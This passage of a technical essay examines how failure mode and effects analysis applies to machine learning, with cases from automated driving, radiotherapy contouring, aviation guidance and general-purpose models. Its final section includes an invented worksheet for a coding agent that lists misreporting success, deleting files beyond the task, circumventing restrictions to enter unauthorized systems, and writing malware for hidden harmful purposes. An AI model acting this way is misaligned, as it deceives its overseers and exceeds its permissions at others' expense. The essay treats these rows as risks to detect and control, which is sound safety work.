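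The causes in these rows can come from the pipeline. In their earlier study of ISO 26262, Salay and colleagues argued that ML has distinctive faults, such as those in the training set or the learning algorithm, but no distinctive failure modes. Like most other software, an ML component fails by giving an incorrect output for some input. On this view, an ML FMEA mostly lists causes, and an analysis of the classifier lists the failure modes they produce.

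*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) uses pedestrian detection as an example, with a table that links types of error to insufficiencies in the model, their causes, and measures against them. One row might cover a model that misses pedestrians carrying large objects because it generalizes poorly from a training set with few such people. That gap in the training data would also belong in the "Collect Data" step of a pipeline FMEA. The paper says that developers also need to work backwards from specific failures found in testing to their causes.

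Both kinds of analysis depend on knowing which errors are hazardous, but Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write that researchers haven't yet systematically studied the hazards that arise from the limitations of neural networks in automated driving. They propose a workflow that combines the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 with an analysis of security threats.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how easily a developer can underrate an error. Their example is a perception module that decides whether a car is on a motorway where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. If the module mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving where it can't steer reliably, and it may leave its lane and hit another vehicle. Their analysis under ISO 26262 gave this hazard a rating too low to require special safety measures, partly because the driver remains responsible for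 the car. ISO 21448 required them to assess the remaining risk, even though the scores for severity and for how easily a driver could regain control were the same.

They then wrote requirements for the module. One is that it must judge correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one wrong judgment in ten hours of driving. The second limit is much stricter. Another requirement has the module update its confidence at least five times a second. If each update counts as a judgment, the module makes at least 180,000 judgments in ten hours, and at 99% accuracy at least 1,800 of them would be wrong. If a team tested only against the 99% figure, the module could pass the "Validate Model" step with that many errors, although the other limit allows only one.

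## FMEA of the clinical workflow in medical practice

A hospital usually buys a neural network ready-made, so it can't run a process FMEA on the pipeline that trained the network. It can still run one on the workflow in which its staff use the network, from a patient's first scan to treatment.

Radiotherapy is the best case to study because its clinics already used FMEA for other procedures. Before treating a tumor with radiation, staff outline the tumor and the healthy organs around it on a scan, which is called contouring. They then plan the direction, shape and strength of the beams. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* (De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues, 2024) describes manual contouring as slow and subjective. Two doctors can outline the same tumor differently, and the same doctor can outline it differently on another occasion. Many clinics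 now have a neural network draw the contours first. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, about two thirds of the 163 respondents used AI contouring routinely.

### Mapping the process

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) set out the usual method in a 2016 report by its Task Group 100. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) summarizes it in four stages. A team maps the process, does an FMEA of each step, uses a fault tree to trace a wrong treatment back to its possible causes, and designs checks against the largest risks.

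The process map serves the same purpose as the kettle's parts list. Staff can check the map by following a patient through the clinic, so it is easier to confirm than the list of training steps that Schmitt and colleagues had to draw up for the ML FMEA.

The team still has to choose how finely to divide the process. *Utilizing process mining in quality management* (Bakhtiari, 2025) reports an FMEA that a radiotherapy department in Pennsylvania carried out before it introduced AI contouring. The process map has four steps: start the contouring software, select a template for the case, review and approve the contours, and export them to the planning system. Staff perform all four steps. The network draws the contours between the second and third, but the map does not list this as a step.

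### The Radiation Planning Assistant

A much more detailed map comes from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which developed the Radiation Planning Assistant to plan treatments automatically. Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) analyzed its use for cervical cancer in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*. That version located the pelvic bones by fitting previously outlined scans to each new scan rather than by using a neural network, but the worksheet shows how analysts treat an automated step.

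Three medical physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the workflow into 30 steps, from the scan to the doctor's approval of the plan. The physicists then listed 68 failure modes with 113 causes. Six physicists at four centers in South Africa and Botswana, all prospective users, compared the list with their own practice and found no substantial discrepancies. This check was useful, but people reviewing a finished list may overlook the same gaps as its writers.

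The team calculated a separate risk priority number (RPN) for each cause, with and without a quality assurance program made up of three kinds of check:

- A second algorithm repeats some tasks independently, and the software flags any disagreement for a person to review.
- The software compares settings with expected values, such as the usual range of beam sizes.
- Staff answer specific questions, such as whether the scan covers enough of the patient.

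These are some of the highest-ranked rows:

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | RPN without checks | RPN with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the isocenter (the point where the beams meet) | Wrong point | Other markers on the scan | 504 | 315 |
| Set the jaws that shape the beam | Inappropriate position | Algorithm error | 420 | 280 |
| Doctor reviews the plan | Review not comprehensive | Human error | 300 | 300 |
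| Find the isocenter | Wrong point | Algorithm error | 288 | 168 or less |
| Scan the patient | Field of view too small | Human error | 280 | 240 |
| Enter the prescription | Default left unchanged | Human error | 252 | 252 |

The team expected the checks to lower the average RPN from 91 to 68 and the number of causes scoring 200 or more from 15 to 7. The checks changed only the detection scores, and the team estimated the size of each change. For example, it assumed that a very effective check would still miss 20% of the failures that had previously gone undetected.

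The occurrence scores for algorithm errors have a firmer basis because the team had run the software on about 500 patients' scans. A failure seen twice, or in 0.4% of scans, scored 6. When a failure had never occurred, the team estimated its score from experience. But a failure that never appeared in 500 scans could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), which is higher than the observed rate that scored 6.

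The jaws' "algorithm error" scored 10 for occurrence, which on the AAPM's scale means it happens in more than 5% of cases. In 500 scans, the software would therefore choose an inappropriate beam shape for more than 25 patients. The FMEA groups all of these failures in one row, which doesn't record what those patients had in common.

### Automation bias and manual review

*Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021) describes a later analysis of the Radiation Planning Assistant, by then an AI-based system. This analysis took far more work than the 2019 one. A team of physicists, doctors, radiation therapists, treatment planners, developers and quality specialists held twenty 90-minute meetings and identified 290 failure modes. Of these, 164 also occur in manual radiotherapy and 126 arise only with the automated tool. The list is more than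 four times as long as the 2019 list, but the two teams analyzed different versions of the tool, so the difference in length doesn't show which list is closer to complete.

The ten highest-ranked failure modes came from software errors, operator errors and automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated result. The developers removed unnecessary input from the user interface and improved the training on why review matters. When the team rescored the worksheet, the highest RPN had fallen from 486 to 288 and the average from 56.3 to 33.7.

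In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025) had teams at eight European centers analyze a hypothetical workflow in which software does everything between the scan and a final manual review. Each center gave three ratings to every failure mode on a shared list and could add failure modes of its own. To make the scores comparable across centers, the researchers divided each rating by the highest value that center had given for that type of rating, then multiplied the three results.

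On this scale, which runs from 0 to 1, manual review had the highest average risk (0.46), followed by automatic contouring (0.44). The difference is too small to mean much, because scores varied widely between centers. The software that passes work from one step to the next scored only 0.07. The centers rated the inability of AI models to generalize to unusual patients as the most serious cause of failure.

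The researchers counted only failure modes that at least two centers had scored, so that one center's high score for a failure mode it had added itself couldn't distort the averages. That is sensible for comparing risks, but it excludes any failure mode that only one center thought of, and an analyst checking a list for gaps would want to start with those.

### Why workflow steps make good components

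Clinical workflow steps meet several of the five conditions for a usable list. They recur from clinic to clinic, so De Kerf and colleagues could use the failure modes in Nealon and colleagues' analysis to help fill in their shared list. Many steps also have exact specifications, so everyone will agree that an export has failed if the planning system receives the wrong patient's contours.

The effects are also fairly easy to trace. Bakhtiari's table includes "wrong planning images selected", caused by human error or poor labeling. If nobody notices, staff plan the treatment around anatomy that may no longer match the patient's. An analyst who examined only the network would miss this failure, because the network might contour the wrong images accurately.

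Clinics can also act on such rows without changing the network. Bakhtiari's team wrote two checklists, and *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto segmentation* reports that automating the steps around contouring reduced eight failure modes, seven of which had severity scores of 7 or more.

Clinics add to their lists as they gain experience. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* describes a department that had to add substantially to its FMEA after a year of AI-driven adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff adjust the plan to the patient's anatomy on the day. The top risk was now that the doctor who knew the patient might be unexpectedly absent, leaving a colleague who knew less about how that patient's contours should look. The original FMEA was therefore incomplete even for the human steps, and a year of use revealed some of the gaps.

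### The network as a single box

The network itself gets much less detail in these analyses. Mercolli and colleagues treat a machine-learning system as one step that takes an input and produces an output, and their simplified FMEA gives three causes for a "faulty model prediction":

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
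| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The scores are illustrative, and the paper warns against using them in a real FMEA. A non-robust model gets the worst possible detection score because its errors are likely to go unnoticed, for example when it misses a tumor and no specialist reviews the images. A model can lack robustness even if it does well in tests. To show this, the researchers trained a network to outline livers on a dataset of scans from 131 patients. It did well on test scans, with an overlap score of 0.857 out of 1. They then altered a scan *x* using a standard formula:

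*x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓC)*

Here *C* is the network's error and *∇ₓC* is how the error changes with each pixel. The formula shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount *ε* in the direction that increases the error. The altered scan looked almost the same to a person, but the network's outline of the liver was clearly worse.

A network can fail on a scan that nobody has tampered with. In *Extensive upfront validation and testing are needed prior to the clinical implementation of AI-based auto-segmentation tools*, Roper describes testing several commercial contouring programs on more than 400 cases. In one case, the software labeled the lower spine as the bladder, although the scan was free of artifacts and the patient's anatomy was unremarkable. In Mercolli and colleagues' table, this error fits only under "non-robust model", since the input was proper and there was no sign of a hardware failure,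 but that entry wouldn't have helped anyone predict the error.

Bakhtiari's table is more useful. Its 11 failure modes, selected from a longer list, include "incorrect organ segmentation", but also "image artifact misinterpretation" and "misidentification of small" organs. A reviewer could use these to decide which scans to examine most closely. However, the rows overlap, because the table lists "sensitivity to image quality" as a separate failure mode and poor image quality as a cause of incorrect segmentation. As in the ML FMEA, causes and failure modes share a column, so it is hard to tell what is missing.

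An analyst could describe a bad contour more precisely without knowing how the network works internally. De Biase and colleagues distinguish over-segmentation, where the outline includes too much, from under-segmentation, where it includes too little. If the outline of a tumor is too small, part of the cancer may get too little radiation. If the outline of a healthy organ is too small, the planning software may send too much radiation through the part left out. An outline can also be missing or around the wrong organ, as in Roper's case. With these categories, the analyst could enter distinct effects and severity scores in the worksheet, but still couldn't say which patients would get which error.

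Finding that out requires testing. Temple and Rowbottom (2024), in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI-based auto-segmentation algorithm*, studied one program's gross failures in patients with head and neck cancer. If other groups did the same for other programs and parts of the body, their results could start a failure-mode library. But software updates could make an entry out of date much sooner than one for a film resistor.

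### Relying on a doctor to catch the error

Mercolli and colleagues argue that a clinic can use an unreliable network safely if the rest of the workflow catches its errors. In their fault tree, a wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the doctors fail to recognize it. The clinic could therefore focus its checks on the doctors' decision, whatever the reason for the network's mistake. This is a strong argument for the single box, because doctors can notice that a contour is wrong without a list of the network's failure modes.

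How much this protects patients depends on how often doctors miss the network's errors. As an invented example, suppose the network draws a harmful contour for 1 patient in 100, and doctors overlook 1 in 20 of these when they check carefully. The error then reaches 1 patient in 2,000. If doctors come to trust the software and overlook 1 in 4, it reaches 1 in 400, even though the network is no worse. Nealon and colleagues found that automation bias was a cause of some of their highest-ranked failures, and several centers in De Kerf and colleagues' study worried that staff who rarely draw contours will become worse at judging them.

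According to De Kerf and colleagues, reviewers easily notice large errors, and small ones do little harm, so the main concern is errors in between. A plausible tumor outline that is slightly too small is probably harder to spot than a bladder drawn around the spine. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) found that the automated workflow gave clinically acceptable results for 86% of 22 patients. Where evaluators preferred the standard workflow, the main reason was that the automated targets were smaller. Automation cut preparation time from 87 minutes to about 9, which makes it tempting to hurry the review that the researchers still consider mandatory.

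Mercolli and colleagues accept that one safeguard may not be enough, and recommend that clinics regularly test the network on their own set of scans, including corrupted and deliberately altered ones. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* instead examined whether users of the Radiation Planning Assistant could detect errors at three points, including when they review and upload contours. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* examines the same question for physicists who check fully automated plans. Such tests can replace a guessed detection score with a measured one, at least for the kinds of error they include.

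### What ISO 14971 and AAMI 34971 ask for

The company that makes the network must look beyond one clinic's workflow. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards, both in normal use and when something has failed, and then to consider the sequences of events through which each hazard could endanger someone. This covers a network that misreads an ordinary scan, even though nothing in the network has broken. The word "foreseeable" limits the duty much as "predictable" does in the military FMEA standard.

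AAMI 34971, guidance from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the standard's process and describes hazards that manufacturers might otherwise overlook, such as those from poorly managed data, bias, users trusting the model too much, and models that keep learning after release.

Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, a trade article, suggests what a manufacturer could document for each AI component to meet the hazard identification clause of ISO 14971:

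- the populations in the training data, and any gaps
- the limits within which the model should work
- unusual inputs
- problems in how clinicians use the output
- risks from retraining after launch

Unlike the single box, the first three make the analyst consider which patients the network might fail. But the team still has to think of those patients itself, as with the ML FMEA's entry on unrepresentative test data.

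Ranjith also suggests basing occurrence scores on test results, so that a model with 94% accuracy has a failure rate of about 6%. That average can hide a much higher failure rate in some groups of patients. Suppose a clinic tests a network on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have metal hip implants, and it draws acceptable contours for 920 of the 950 without implants and 20 of the 50 with them. The network is 94% accurate overall, but it fails for about 3% of the patients without implants and 60% of those with them. Ranjith recommends setting a performance threshold for each subgroup, which would reveal this problem only if someone had defined patients with implants as a subgroup.

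### Language models in the clinic

Published FMEAs of language models in clinical use are still rare. In one example, Faught, Klages and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, had six medical physicists at Ohio State University analyze a language model that would advise staff on departmental policies and professional guidelines. (Researchers have also used language models to help write FMEAs, as in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, but that is a separate use.)

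Treating the network as a single box is harder to justify for a policy adviser than for a contouring program. A contouring program has a fixed task, and a doctor can compare its outlines with the scan. Staff can ask a policy adviser almost anything, and they ask because they don't know the answer, so they would have trouble noticing a mistake. An analyst could divide "wrong answer" into more useful failure modes, such as citing a policy that the department has replaced, leaving out an exception, or inventing a rule. The department could then test for each one by checking the adviser's answers against its own documents.

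It is an open question whether the usual clinical method, an FMEA organized around the steps of a process, is adequate for AI. A study in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), from the European radiotherapy society's annual meeting, examines this in a pilot on commercial contouring software. It starts from the premise that newer frameworks for AI risk consider broader categories than this kind of FMEA does.

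## General failure categories that cover every case

An analyst can list the ways a contour might be wrong without any record of past failures, because the list follows from what a contour is for. Analysts often start this way when no failure-mode library exists, using general categories of failure to perform a function. Such categories can cover every possible failure, but they become less useful to an engineer as they get broader.

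### Seven ways to fail at a function

The car industry commonly uses a set of categories from the *FMEA Handbook*, which the US Automotive Industry Action Group and the German Association of the Automotive Industry published in 2019. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, list its seven categories. The examples in the right-hand column are invented, for a detector that reports the positions of pedestrians to a car's braking system:

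| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No function | Does not work, or suddenly stops | Produces no output |
| Partial function | Loss of performance | Finds adults but not small children |
| Degraded function | Loss of performance over time | Gets worse over months as the camera lens wears |
| Intermittent function | Starts and stops at random | Keeps losing and finding the same pedestrian |
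| Unintended function | Operates without a command or at the wrong time | Reports a lamp post as a pedestrian |
| Exceeding function | Operates above the acceptable limit | Overestimates the distance to a pedestrian |
| Delayed function | Operates after the intended time | Reports a pedestrian too late for gentle braking |

Analysts use these categories to prompt ideas, much like the guide words in the ML FMEA. Analysts still need a specification with measurable limits, because engineers measure a failure in the same unit as the function, such as meters for a distance.

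A set of categories is logically exhaustive if it comes from yes-or-no questions and the analyst follows up every answer. For example, the analyst can ask whether the component produced an output, then whether the output arrived at the right time, and then whether its value was within the limits. A number outside its limits must be either too high or too low. Every failure gives a "no" to at least one of these questions, so none can fall outside the list. This proof requires no data and applies to neural networks as well as to simpler components.

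The seven categories don't come from a chain of questions like this, and the handbook doesn't present them as the only ones possible. For instance, none specifically covers an output that is correct but too early.

### One category for every error

In their study of ISO 26262, Salay and colleagues reduce the list to a single category, "an incorrect output for some input". They reason that a poor training set or a badly chosen learning algorithm can only raise a network's error rate. Since most software failures also take this form, they conclude that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis applies to networks.

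To see why this category is complete, let *f(x)* be the network's output for an input *x*, and let *R(x)* be the set of outputs that would be acceptable for that input. The inputs on which the network fails are then:

*F = { x : f(x) is not in R(x) }*

Every input is either in *F* or not, so an FMEA with the single row "incorrect output for some input" covers every failure of the network. But the row doesn't help us find even one member of *F*. It would be the same for the bear classifier, a contouring program and a pedestrian detector, and its end effect could range from nothing to a death. This is vacuous completeness, which means covering every case with categories so general that we learn little from them.

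Even this limited completeness depends on knowing *R(x)*. Salay and colleagues cite an earlier argument that some functions, such as recognizing a pedestrian, may be impossible to specify fully. People can also be harmed when every output is acceptable. For example, a driver may stop watching the road because the car seems smarter than it is. Salay and colleagues recommend broadening the standard's definition of a hazard to include such cases.

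They used their single category to argue that the standard should require tools for finding the faults behind wrong outputs, such as methods for tracing a wrong label back to bad training data. They didn't propose it as a worksheet row.

### Splitting the category for a pedestrian detector

An analyst can divide "incorrect output" further without losing any coverage. Suppose the pedestrian detector reports only positions. The analyst compares its reports with the real pedestrians in the scene, and matches each report to at most one pedestrian within 2 meters. There are then four ways to be wrong:

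- Miss: a pedestrian has no matching report.
- Invent: a report has no matching pedestrian.
- Misplace: a matching report is more than half a meter off.
- Report late: a matching report arrives after the time limit.

These four categories cover every error this detector can make, but a detector that also reported which way people were walking would need a fifth. The analyst chose the 2-meter rule. Under it, if the detector reports a pedestrian 3 meters from the nearest real one, the report counts as an invention and the real pedestrian counts as missed. A different rule would move some errors between categories, but every error would still fit in one of them.

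The four categories are more useful than one because they have different effects. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car may not brake. If it detects one that isn't there, the car may brake unnecessarily and the vehicle behind may hit it. But the analyst still can't tell from the categories which pedestrians the detector will miss.

The analyst could split each category by the circumstances. With four context variables, such as lighting, weather, distance and clothing, and five values for each, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations per category, or 2,500 cells across the four categories. One cell might be "misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, 40 to 60 meters away, at night, in rain", and a team could stage that situation on a test track.

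These 2,500 cells also cover every failure, as long as the five values of each variable cover every possibility. But any four variables divided this way would do the same. If the analyst replaced the pedestrian's clothing with the paint color of the car carrying the detector, there would still be 2,500 cells and no gaps. Full coverage is therefore no evidence that the analyst chose the right variables.

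A badly chosen set of variables can hide a serious problem. Suppose the detector misses 1% of most pedestrians but 60% of those pushing bicycles, who make up 2% of the pedestrians in every combination of circumstances. The overall miss rate would be about 2.2% in every cell, so the grid would not reveal the problem with bicycles. Adding a variable for what people are pushing or carrying would reveal it, but someone would have to think of doing so. Each extra variable with five values also multiplies the number of cells by five. With ten variables there would be about 39 million cells, far more than any team could test.

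### A test for whether a category is useful

The analyst can use logic alone to guarantee that the categories cover every case, without knowing anything about the detector. But to make the categories useful, the analyst has to add knowledge or guesses about what affects the detector, and these may be wrong or incomplete. Splitting the categories more finely doesn't remove this problem, because the analyst can't work out which variables matter by logic alone.

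Analysts can use broad and specific categories on one worksheet, with specific rows under each broad heading and an "other" row for the rest. But most neural networks have no record of past failures like the one for the amplifiers in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, so the "other" row could contain most of the failures that matter.

A practical check on a failure category is whether it would change a design, a test or a monitor (a device or program that watches for trouble during use). This check applies both to detectors and to the capabilities of general-purpose models. "Reports late" passes because an engineer can add a timer that hands control to a backup. "Misses pedestrians in dark clothing at night" passes because it could lead to a night-time test or a thermal camera. A category based on the color of the car carrying the detector fails because the color wouldn't change what engineers do.

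Engineers can catch some cases of "invents a pedestrian" if they know something about what real pedestrians are like. Salay and colleagues suggest writing that knowledge as partial specifications. For example, if a specification says a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, software can reject any report of a taller one.

The category "incorrect output for some input" is barely useful. It gives engineers a reason to install a second recognizer, trained on different data, and to treat disagreement between the two as a warning. Salay and colleagues recommend this, but an engineer could have thought of it without doing an FMEA.

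### Separating content from timing

Campean and colleagues adapt the handbook's categories to systems with AI components according to the type of output each component produces. A distance is a continuous variable, so it can be too large or too small. A speed limit read from a road sign is a categorical variable, which takes one of a fixed set of values. They argue that "degraded" and "exceeding" don't apply to a categorical output, because it can only be correct or incorrect.

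For categorical outputs, they cross the content of the output with its timing:

| Content | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Incorrect | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

This grid covers every logically possible case. The paper adds "early function" to the handbook's seven categories. An analyst could already file an early output under "unintended function", but the new category is meant to remind engineers to consider early outputs and to stop different teams from classifying the same event differently.

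A correct but late output is harder to classify. If the system can compensate for the delay, the failure is intermittent, but if the delay is long, the output is effectively missing. The analyst therefore has to judge the delay's effect while still listing the failure modes, which can bias the judgment. Campean and colleagues would avoid this by grading delays in advance in the timing specification.

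They try out the categories on a cruise control that adjusts a car's speed to the road signs it reads. The sign reader has two main outputs, the speed limit and the distance to where it begins. They analyze each output separately, then combine the results into what they call "a complete list of function failure modes". The list includes some failures that are easy to overlook, such as the right speed limit with too long a distance.

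But the category "partial function" covers every wrong speed limit that arrives on time. A car that reads a 120 sign as 30 may brake hard on a motorway, while one that reads a 30 sign as 120 may speed up outside a school. These failures need different tests and probably different monitors. With ten possible speed limits, there are 90 such mistakes. The case study also covers a proposed feature before anyone has chosen a design, so it can't show which signs a real network would misread.

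### Accurate outputs that cause harm

A list of wrong outputs leaves out any harm that follows from a right one. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, address this by starting from hazards instead of failures. They ask two questions about a hazardous output: was it accurate, and was it what the developers expected from their testing? The answers give four hazard contribution modes, for which they provide these examples:

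| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to an old lane marking that no longer applies |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by banking left, which its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both to bank right |
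| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

An accurate output can be hazardous because Smith and colleagues judge accuracy, compliance with requirements and safety by separate limits. Suppose a lane-keeping system measures its distance from the edge of the lane. Its developers call an error of up to 10 centimeters accurate, and the requirement allows 20. On a narrow road, anything over 5 centimeters might be unsafe. An error of 8 centimeters would then be accurate and would meet the requirement, but could still put the car in danger. (The numbers are invented.)

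An analyst could fit such cases into Salay and colleagues' single category by defining the acceptable outputs *R(x)* as the safe ones. The category would then cover every hazardous output again, but the analyst would know even less about what *R(x)* contains.

The four modes partly pass the test for usefulness, because the expected and unexpected modes lead to different designs. Smith and colleagues expect developers to deal with the expected modes mainly by prevention, for example by including roadworks in the training data, and put more weight on monitors and backups that work while the system is running for the unexpected ones. But an analyst can't fill in the "unexpected" rows with specific cases beforehand, because any case written down is no longer unexpected.

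Any hazardous output must fit one of the four modes, since each question has only two answers. Smith and colleagues nevertheless say the modes are not meant to be complete and analysts should use them alongside FMEA. They also leave out interactions between components, although a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on what the others do.

### Errors that are dangerous only in sequence

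All the categories so far describe one output at a time, but a pedestrian detector processes many images every second. If it misses someone in one image, it will usually have another chance to detect them a moment later. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, therefore analyze sequences of errors. STEAM is their model of how such sequences lead to harm, and MoSAFE is a method for finding the dangerous ones.

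Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary vehicle that its camera could first detect 60 meters away. If the car brakes at 5 meters per second squared, it needs 40 meters to stop. It has 20 meters to spare, which is one second of travel, or ten images at ten images per second. The detector can therefore miss the vehicle in the first few images without causing a crash. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 meters per second squared, it needs 50 meters, and the margin falls to five images. (These figures are also invented, and ignore other delays.)

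An FMEA row that reads "misses the vehicle for longer than half a second on a wet road" is much more useful to an engineer than one that reads "misses the vehicle", because it contains a limit to test against and a threshold for a monitor. It also distinguishes a detector whose misses are scattered from one with the same average error rate that misses the same vehicle ten times in a row.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive such limits by working backwards from a hazardous behavior of the whole car, such as failing to brake for a stationary vehicle. They use models of the car and the road to find which patterns of error would cause it. One pattern might be that the detector misses an obstacle for too long in total during the approach, whether in one stretch or several. MoSAFE thus produces a kind of fault tree with error patterns as its nodes, and an FMEA can use these patterns as failure modes.

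They also choose context variables by asking whether a condition affects what the sensors receive, and whether it affects how likely the car's behavior is to cause harm. An obstacle's presence affects both, while its color affects only the camera image. Road friction affects only the likelihood of harm, so a team that looked only at images might leave it out. Analysts can ignore conditions that affect neither. These questions would remove the paint color of the detector's own car from the grid of 2,500 cells, but they wouldn't add people pushing bicycles unless someone had already suggested them.

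### Whether a learned model has failure modes at all

Aviation engineers disagree about whether a trained model has failure modes. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have a joint committee drafting guidance on machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Ganesh Pai, one of the three researchers behind the hazard contribution modes, described the dispute in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He wrote that opinion was split over machine learning as it already was over ordinary software.

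The case against assigning failure modes to a neural network is that a finished model is software, which doesn't wear out or break. If it gives a wrong output, the error was there when it was installed, so the only question is whether the developers did their work properly. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft of the guidance, takes this view. It treats a deployed model as either correct and qualified for use, or incorrect and not qualified. It treats only the hardware that runs the model as able to fail at random.

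The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the opposite view in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It expects applicants to draw up a taxonomy of a machine-learned component's failures, and to evaluate its possible failure modes and the means of detecting them. If a safety assessment needs numbers, applicants should use the model's measured performance to conservatively estimate the probability of each failure mode. Pai thinks this contradicts EASA's own position that software has neither failure modes nor a failure rate.

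EASA has the better argument on failure modes. Salay and colleagues point out that a machine-learned model seldom gets everything right, even on its test data, so developers must assume that it will sometimes fail. The committee's presentation also describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted error. A "correct" model can therefore still misread a runway, and the aircraft's FMEA needs a row for the effects of that error.

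The objection is stronger against failure rates, because a fixed model's error rate depends on its inputs. Suppose a model misreads 1 runway image in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 by night. An airline with 10% of its landings at night would see about 3 errors per 1,000 images, while one with half its landings at night would see more than 10. EASA acknowledges that its error estimates are averages, and that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging".

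Aviation grades equipment from A (most serious) to E by how serious its failure would be, and neither EASA's 2024 paper nor the draft guidance yet allows machine learning at levels A or B. The draft covers only models that learned from labeled examples and do not change once in service.

The first ballot on ARP6983 drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was planning a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference, lists two newer EASA documents. The first, from November 2025, is a proposed set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the regulatory team at CAE, a flight training company, reads them as requiring a risk assessment that considers both traditional failure modes and new hazards specific to AI. The second, from June 2026, is a proposed third issue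 of the concept paper, which EASA has extended to further techniques, including reinforcement learning.

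## Capabilities as the units of an FMEA for general-purpose models

A pedestrian detector has one job, so an analyst can list the ways it can fail at that job. For a general-purpose model, which has no single job, an analyst could treat each capability as a function and give it its own rows on an FMEA worksheet. A capability is a kind of task the model can perform, such as translating a letter, writing a program or planning a journey.

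Using capabilities as the units would fit the usual method, since an FMEA can start from functions instead of physical parts. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports how 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning first reacted to FMEA.

### Rows for writing and running code

Suppose the model works as an agent, which means that it can act through software tools as well as answer questions. An analyst might state one of its functions as "write and run code that does what the user asked, using only the files and systems the user has permission to use". These are two rows under each of three headings (the entries are invented):

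| Heading | Failure mode | Possible cause | End effect | Means of detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls short | Code runs but gives a wrong result | Model misread the request | User relies on a wrong figure | Tests that the model did not write | Require such tests before anyone uses the code |
| Falls short | Reports success although the code failed | Model skipped its final check | Faulty software goes into service | Run the code again outside the agent | Accept work only after that run |
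| Exceeds its authorization | Deletes files outside the task | Permissions are too broad | User loses data | Compare the changed files with the task | Narrow the permissions and keep backups |
| Exceeds its authorization | Gets around a restriction to finish the task | Task is impossible within the rules | Agent enters systems it has no right to use | Alarm on traffic to unapproved addresses | Stop the agent automatically |
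| Works as intended for a harmful user | Writes effective malicious software | User hides the purpose | Strangers lose data or money | Screen requests | Limit who can use the capability |
| Works as intended for a harmful user | Writes a harmless-looking part of a harmful program | User splits the project across conversations | Strangers lose data or money | Look for patterns across conversations | Review suspicious accounts |

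Only the rows under "falls short" describe failures in the usual FMEA sense, because in the other four rows the code works.

An analyst can turn overreach into an ordinary failure by writing the limits into the function, as the example does with "permission to use". The car industry's category "exceeding function" can also include overreach, but it assumes a limit set in advance, such as a top speed. An agent's limits depend on who gave the instruction, what they meant by it, and what the owners of other systems allow. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest giving an agent a written procedure like the one a company gives a junior operator, one that lists permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, and points at which the agent must stop and ask. They would have separate software enforce the procedure so that the agent can't waive it.

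Rewording the function helps less with misuse. The same program for finding weak points in a network can be useful to the company that owns the network and dangerous when a thief uses it, so nobody could find a failure by inspecting the program. As with an accurate output that proves hazardous, the harm comes from the circumstances, in this case the user's purpose.

Improving a capability also affects the headings differently. A model that gets better at programming makes fewer mistakes, so the occurrence scores under "falls short" go down. But any malicious software it writes also works better, and it may become more skilled at getting around restrictions. Improving a capability can therefore make some rows of the worksheet better and others worse, unlike fitting a more reliable relay in the kettle.

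### Testing capabilities against the five conditions

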